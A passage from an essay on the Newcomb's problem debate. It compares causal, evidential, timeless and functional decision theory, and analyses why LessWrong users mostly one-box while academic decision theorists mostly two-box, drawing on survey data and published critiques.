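Whether the cells in which Omega is wrong are empty depends on what a type is. PhilosophyStudent had suggested the brain state that Omega examined, and someone in that state might still change their mind later. If Omega is right 99% of the time, one person in a hundred ends up in one of these cells, so such outcomes are rare but not impossible. If a type is instead a complete deterministic algorithm, together with all the input it will receive before choosing, it determines the act and the cells are empty. But such an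 agent can only be in one cell of the table. Under TDT, it compares the two cells in which Omega is right, and one of those is just as impossible for it as the cells that Creutzer rules out. A one-boxer can still prefer that comparison because it fits what you know about Omega's accuracy, but the fact that some cells are impossible isn't enough to count against CDT.

A commenter in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* suspected that the two sides were discussing different problems. The commenter quoted David Wolpert's result that one-boxing and two-boxing rest on "mutually inconsistent assumptions" about the underlying graph. Neal rejects this reading. A prediction can be correlated with a choice without the choice causing it, and causal decision theorists accept the correlation but don't use it to value the acts.

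PhilosophyStudent asked Creutzer whether LessWrong needed a new decision theory or only a new account of what a decision is, since CDT would take one box if a decision and a type were the same thing. Creutzer answered that the two are different but logically dependent, and that TDT can reason about this dependence while CDT can't. Salamon's diagrams give PhilosophyStudent's suggestion some support, because all three agents perform the same surgery and differ only in where they perform it. But a mathematical function doesn't physically act on anything, so the arrow from the algorithm to Omega's belief is not causal in the usual sense. A CDT that treated algorithms as decisions would also need a broader idea of causation.

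### The mirror

The researcher Paul Christiano attacked the dominance argument by applying it to a prisoner's dilemma against a mirror. Dominance recommends defecting, as in any prisoner's dilemma, but this is plainly bad advice because the mirror will do whatever you do. Two-boxers have to say that Newcomb's problem is different because your choice doesn't cause the prediction, or because the prediction came first. Christiano asked, "why is a causal connection privileged?" People feel that it is, he argued, because human decisions matter almost entirely through their effects, and because CDT is easier to follow than EDT, which requires an accurate model of yourself. People would therefore find CDT natural even if it were wrong.

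Robert_Unwin agreed with Christiano but explained that causation had seemed so important because only causal connections still hold when you act on them. White teeth are correlated with a lower risk of lung cancer, for example, but whitening your teeth won't protect your lungs.

This is a good reason to trust causal connections, but it doesn't rule out logical ones. If Omega runs your algorithm, the match between your act and the prediction also holds whatever you decide. The one-boxer in PhilosophyStudent's dialogue makes a similar complaint, calling it an "ad hoc, unmotivated restriction" to count causal consequences but not logical ones. "Me" replies that a follower of EDT could make the same complaint about ignoring evidence. The two-boxer can answer both complaints by saying that the point of a decision is to make good results happen, not to collect evidence of them or derive them in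 a calculation.

PhilosophyStudent worried that the two sides were about to start "trading intuitions" again, and it is hard to see how they could avoid it. The comparison with EDT is weaker than it looks, because Susan's smoking is evidence of a lesion that her decision can't affect, whereas a prediction made by running her algorithm would match whatever she decided. But the two-boxer can reply that a prediction can match a decision without being an effect of it. Robert_Unwin later said that a one-boxing program logically determines the money without causing it. PhilosophyStudent accepted that there could be better ways than causation to credit decisions with winnings, and maintained only that causation was a natural one.

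### If 17 × 23 were 392

TDT still needs an account of what else would be different if an algorithm had a different output. Salamon begins her post with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about some butter that somebody ate yesterday and never heated. It seems true that the butter would have melted if it had been heated to 150°F, and false that it would not have. But elementary logic counts both statements as true, because it counts any "if" statement with a false first half as true. A causal graph solves the problem for butter, since you can change the temperature without changing the laws of physics. This doesn't work for an algorithm's output, which is a mathematical fact and can't be changed without changing others.

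Suppose that two calculators both work out 17 × 23 and get 391. If the answer were 392, presumably both would show 392. It is less clear whether 23 × 17 would also be 392, or whether 34 × 23 would be 784. If you change everything that follows from the false equation, you can soon prove anything, so you need a rule for where to stop. TDT needs such a rule to determine which predictors and other agents would change along with its own output.

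In her diagrams, Salamon simply draws an arrow wherever the connection seems clear. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov compared "platonic computation" to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. He pointed out that you may never find out whether two programs always give the same results. He thought it would be better to compare the physical processes in two heads directly than to relate both to an abstract computation.

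The gap matters most when two agents are similar but not identical. A supporter of TDT in the same discussion would consider defecting against another human in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because the other person probably isn't using TDT. The commenter thought that most people who have studied the problem have learned to defect, and that those who cooperate by instinct are running a different algorithm, being honourable. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper on FDT assumes that the agent already has a graph of causal and logical connections, and leaves open how to construct one. If Omega runs an exact copy of your program, it is obvious where to draw the connection, but the standard statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't say how Omega makes its predictions.

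### How does Omega know?

A reader called anotherblackhat compared two Omegas with the same perfect record. T-Omega uses a time machine to see your choice. C-Omega is a con man who visits billions of planets and flips a coin to decide whether to fill the box, and on Earth he happens to have been right every time. The reader would take one box from T-Omega and both from C-Omega, and asked which one the original Omega resembles.

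CDT, EDT and TDT all give the same answers as anotherblackhat if you know how each predictor works. The time machine lets your choice cause the prediction, so CDT favors taking one box. A coin flip is independent of your choice, so the expected payoff is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, whatever the con man's record. A predictor's past accuracy is therefore not enough to decide what to do. Another reader replied that the original Omega runs a simulation of you, but anotherblackhat could not find this in LessWrong's statements of the problem or in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column about it.

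The mechanism is central to Neal's defence of two-boxing. He thinks that a real predictor could beat the 50.05% threshold by sorting people into categories, and that you should then take both boxes. To make this easier to see, he describes an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto, and you know only that the share who would take one box is either 80% or 20%. If you think these equally likely and regard yourself as typical, choosing one box should make you 80% confident that the box is full:

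0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, the expected payoff is then $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents. The Torontonians who take both boxes therefore always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, so in this case the argument from wealth favours two-boxing.

Neal argues that the standard problem with categories differs only in having more complicated common causes. He borrows a story from the philosopher John Pollock, in which the predictor relies on a gene and you can test for it after the boxes are ready. You would take both boxes whatever the result, so you may as well take both without the test. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that you face different problems before and after the test, because once you know your gene, your act is no longer evidence about the box. TDT's advice in Toronto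 depends on who counts as running your algorithm, and TDT has no rule for deciding that. If enough other Torontonians count, the majority's choice changes with your output and you should take one box. Otherwise you should take both.

### Simulated choosers

Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction, at 99.99% for example, would require a detailed simulation of your thoughts. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. You would then not know whether you were the real person or the simulated one, and your choice would have different effects in each case:

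- If you are real, taking one box loses you $1,000.
- If you are simulated, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real person's opaque box.

If you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, taking one box gains the real person 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on average. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, provided you would care about the real person if you were the simulation. Two readers of *Why one-box?* had raised the same possibility in 2013, and PhilosophyStudent expected two-boxers to disagree among themselves about it.

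This makes one-boxing acceptable to a follower of CDT, but Neal recognises that the problem may no longer be Newcomb's, since you can't be sure that the boxes were filled before you chose. The argument also depends on the simulation being conscious. If Omega could work out your program's output without creating anyone who might be you, a follower of CDT would again take both boxes, while a follower of TDT would still take one.

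Neal also uses simulations to question the idea that you and your copies must choose alike. Suppose Omega runs three simulations and predicts the majority's choice, and every version of you takes one box with probability p. The best value of p is about 0.99983, which earns 8 cents more on average than always taking one box. Letting the versions differ occasionally helps because a single simulation that takes both boxes can't change the majority. This counts against treating them all as one person making one choice, but it is compatible with TDT if the algorithm's output is p, which all the versions share.

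### Changing everyone's decision theory

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) models the problem without logical arrows. In his graph, the decision theory a person follows is an ordinary cause of their act. It may also influence the prediction, for instance through eye movements or brain activity that the predictor can measure. The predictor may also use background facts such as age and education. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should give the whole population to maximize average wealth.

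With a sufficiently accurate predictor, everyone takes one box under EDT and both under CDT. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when the policy-maker chooses CDT instead of EDT. Choosing CDT gains each person the $1,000 in the clear box but costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average. EDT therefore does better if Δ is above 0.001 and worse if it is below. If the prediction depends entirely on people's decision theory, Δ is 1 and each person gets $999,000 more under EDT.

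The two-boxer in PhilosophyStudent's dialogue could accept all of this, because it concerns which theory to give people before the prediction, not what to do once the boxes are ready. Sjölander's graph also has the same limit as Salamon's graph of the agent's circuitry, in that a shared decision theory matters only where it has a physical influence. But Sjölander replaces the question of what follows from an algorithm's output with the question of how far predictions change when people's way of deciding changes, which an experiment could in principle answer. A predictor's accuracy doesn't show how large that change would be. A predictor that relied only on age and education might be right 99% of the time because people of different ages and educations happen to follow different theories. If the policy-maker then switched everyone to CDT, the predictions would stay the same, Δ would be zero,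 and CDT would come out $1,000 ahead.

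## Why LessWrong and academic decision theorists disagree

When Shulman asked in June 2013 why LessWrong members one-box, he was comparing the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, with LessWrong's 2012 survey of its own users. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* gives the faculty figures, and *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* adds those for undergraduates, specialists and LessWrong. Bourget and Chalmers repeated their survey in 2020. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the overall result, and Rob Bensinger's LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives the decision theorists' answers.

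| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 65.4% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 12.9% |
| LessWrong users, 2012 | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% | 32.0% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% | 30.8% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | not given |

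Many people picked neither option. Of the 217 undergraduates, 114 did not know the problem well enough to answer, and only 75 picked an option, splitting almost evenly. Among those who did pick, 60% of the 2009 faculty and 70% of the specialists chose two boxes, while 90% of LessWrong users chose one. LessWrong users were therefore further from an even split than the specialists, of whom only 27 picked an option.

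The 2020 percentages leave out 714 philosophers who skipped the question or did not know the problem, whereas the 2009 figures count such people under "other". The 2020 survey also covered many more departments, so the rise in one-boxing from 21.3% in 2009 to 31.2% in 2020 is no evidence that philosophers changed their minds. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a post about a language model's views on decision theory, cites a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 LessWrong users in which one-boxing was again about nine times as popular as two-boxing.

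People outside LessWrong one-box too. In 1974, 483 of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who sent in an answer after Gardner's discussion of the problem chose one box. People who write to magazines aren't a random sample, and a reader of *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong discussion of such results, noted that the largest polls came closest to an even split. But LessWrong is unusually close to unanimous, and most of its members who answered a poll by Shulman put their confidence in one-boxing at 99% or more. Shulman meant this as a weak test of whether they one-box as a hedge, because they are unsure which theory is right. People that confident have little need to hedge, though some may have been sure only that hedging is wise.

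### Which decision, or which theory?

PhilosophyStudent suggested in the 19 June thread that philosophers ask which decision wins, while LessWrong asks which decision theory wins. The philosopher Richard Chappell had already argued on the forum in 2010 for a similar distinction, between the dispositions it is desirable to have and the acts that are rational.

PhilosophyStudent meant this mainly to explain the views of members who had not studied decision theory. These members see that one-boxers get rich, conclude that one-boxing is the best policy, and wrongly assume that philosophers deny this, so they have not yet disagreed with philosophers about anything. PhilosophyStudent partly blamed this mistake on LessWrong's habit of reducing the case for two-boxing to a slogan. PhilosophyStudent did not comment on members who had studied the subject, because he or she did not know their views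 well enough.

Yudkowsky rejected the explanation. He wrote that TDT is a way to choose among decisions, not among theories, and that its answer in Newcomb's problem is the rational decision. He thought counting only physical consequences was no more rational than counting only causes that "work through blue things instead of red things". He also doubted that the explanation fitted casual readers, since LessWrong's introductions to TDT argued directly for one-boxing rather than presenting TDT as the theory a follower of CDT should adopt.

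PhilosophyStudent replied that two-boxers could still be right in their own sense of "decision", even if that sense is little use for designing an AI. LessWrong members were too quick to think that philosophers play the game badly, when the better complaint was that "they're playing the wrong game".

The 2012 survey recorded what people would do but not why, so it can't show who was right about casual readers. For specialists, the exchange counts against PhilosophyStudent's explanation, because Yudkowsky understood the distinction between decisions and theories and still held that two-boxers choose the wrong act.

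### Parfit's robber and programs that read each other

The two groups also learned different tools. Philosophers have Parfit's work on "rational irrationality". In his best-known example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to carry them out. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally. Anyone who accepts this example can easily say that in Newcomb's problem it is rational to acquire a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

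Yudkowsky wanted one theory that would secure the same advantages without recommending anything that was irrational by its own standard. An agent following such a theory would ignore the robber without taking the drug, because ignoring threats is the best response to people who make them. He took the need to bind yourself in advance as a sign that your theory is maximising the wrong thing.

Shulman pointed to research on programs that can read each other's source code. In a prisoner's dilemma, you can write a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program will cooperate even if they meet only once. Shulman guessed that new graduate students who read this research would move toward one-boxing, but he doubted that they would go all the way from almost 3 to 1 in favor of two-boxing to 9 to 1 in favor of one-boxing.

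In the comments on PhilosophyStudent's post, Robert_Unwin defended the program approach by its results. It had given good answers to Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, and simple coordination problems that Robert_Unwin thought CDT gets wrong. It had also revealed links between decision-making, computability and logic that philosophers had barely explored. Robert_Unwin compared it to Bayesian probability, which they thought deserves study because it is so useful, even without an overwhelming argument from first principles.

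Robert_Unwin also gave a rough argument against judging decisions by what they cause. Someone who wins the lottery on the tenth try wins because of their last choice of numbers, but this hardly makes playing the lottery wise. PhilosophyStudent answered that two-boxers judge a decision by its expected results, and by that standard buying the ticket was also a mistake. On the main point PhilosophyStudent largely agreed, and thought there were good arguments for studying types of agent. A two-boxer can accept this, because studying types of agent can be useful without showing what to do once the boxes are full.

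### Training, selection and influence

Shulman also offered more ordinary explanations. Philosophers become more inclined to two-box as they specialise, and LessWrong members have less philosophical training. Almost everything posted on the forum about decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Shulman thought opinion might shift if academics argued for two-boxing on the forum, or if members felt less social pressure to one-box.

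Other commenters attributed the disagreement to Yudkowsky's influence. One suggested that his arguments might persuade people, that the forum might attract and keep people who already agreed, or that members might be copying a respected figure. The same commenter added that one-boxing might simply be right. Another replied that its being right would explain nothing unless LessWrong members were also better than philosophers at spotting the right answer. This commenter compared the forum to a university department with a leading advocate of some theory, where nobody would be surprised to find the theory unusually popular.

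Philosophers also learn decision theory from specialists who mostly two-box, and students who find CDT convincing may be more likely to stay in the field. Specialists could differ from undergraduates because they understand the problem better, because their teachers influenced them, or because those who disagreed were more likely to leave. A survey taken at one time can't show which. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* leaves the same uncertainty about other groups that resemble LessWrong. They also favour one-boxing, but LessWrong may have influenced them, or people of this sort may prefer it anyway.

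The survey data count against several members' view that two-boxers cannot accept being predictable. Decision theory specialists were more likely than other faculty to think that the mind is physical and that free will is compatible with determinism. A commenter also pointed out that philosophers who believe in a free will that escapes determinism were more likely to one-box. Theists were also more likely to one-box, though the correlation was only 0.125.

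Bensinger considered a related idea, that one-boxers identify with their algorithm and two-boxers with their body. In 2020, 67% of decision theorists held a psychological view of personal identity, on which you survive if your mind continues, compared with 44% of philosophers in similar departments. If the idea were right, decision theorists should one-box more than those philosophers, but they one-box less. But the 67% comes from only 18 people, and Bensinger allowed that decision theorists may not have worked out what their view implies.

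The surveys have done little to change minds on LessWrong. In replies collected on a forum user's comment page, *All of 2box!'s Comments + Replies*, one member said that the 2020 results were not very surprising after those of 2009, and that they already knew the arguments on both sides well. Another, MondSemmel, thought LessWrong members held their view too firmly for one survey to change it much.

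### Waiting for a better write-up

Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to bad luck. Philosophers had found a persuasive technical theory that recommends taking two boxes, and showing why you should take one requires an even more technical theory, which nobody had yet given them. He wrote that "Better TDT writeups are on the way", and thought that if a good enough one converted the field, it would show that philosophers had no other important motive for two-boxing.

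LessWrong's specialists had not yet agreed on what to write up. Yudkowsky admitted in the same thread that TDT lacked a good procedure for working out what follows from an algorithm's output. He also described UDT as drawing a sharp line between the agent and the rest of the universe. People who had worked on UDT for years, including Wei Dai, replied that their versions drew no such line.

Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point, but that it was unclear and overlooked similar proposals by the philosophers Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.

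Schwarz's main technical complaint was that the paper doesn't explain how to assign probabilities when you suppose that an algorithm has an output it does not have, a gap Yudkowsky had admitted in 2013. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could adapt a theorem of Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences. Schwarz doubted this because Joyce's proof assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent, and an agent that supposes a false output while still believing basic arithmetic has contradictory beliefs.

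Schwarz also rejected FDT's advice. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never be in this position again. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz found this insane, because "You are being blackmailed" and can no longer avoid it. He admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from premises the other accepted.

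Another of his examples is meant to show that FDT can make its followers worse off. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells you to have children, and its followers lead worse lives than followers of CDT. As with the wealth of one-boxers, this result depends on whom you compare. A defender could object that the example compares only people who exist, while FDT's advice is based on the chance of existing at all.

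A commenter replied that such cases are impossible with perfect prediction, because a blackmailer would never threaten someone who was going to refuse. Schwarz answered that his predictors can make mistakes, so followers of FDT sometimes face blackmail. On LessWrong, the user dxu argued that you can't assume you are the real victim, since you might be the hypothetical one whose response the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz was sure that he was real and saw no argument for why the hypothetical victim should matter to his choice. dxu's argument would be stronger if the blackmailer ran conscious simulations, as in Neal's argument about Omega, but a blackmailer can predict people without doing that.

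Schwarz proposed that someone designing an agent could keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying will refuse blackmail, and one that cares about its twin's prison sentence will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Such agents would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours.

In 2020, three years after the FDT paper, decision theorists still favoured two boxes, by 73% to 23% in departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009. The 2020 figures cover only 22 people, and the two surveys counted answers differently, so they don't establish that two-boxing had become more popular. They also aren't a clean test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because he had asked for a good enough write-up, and Schwarz's report gives reasons to think the field had not received one. Soares and the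 philosopher Ben Levinstein published a defence of FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but only in 2020, the year of the survey.

Some academic work has moved toward LessWrong's standard by another route. A review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* describes the philosopher Preston Greene's "success-first" approach, which judges decision theories by how well they bring about what is ultimately valuable. Applied to people's dispositions to choose, the approach recommends one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent.
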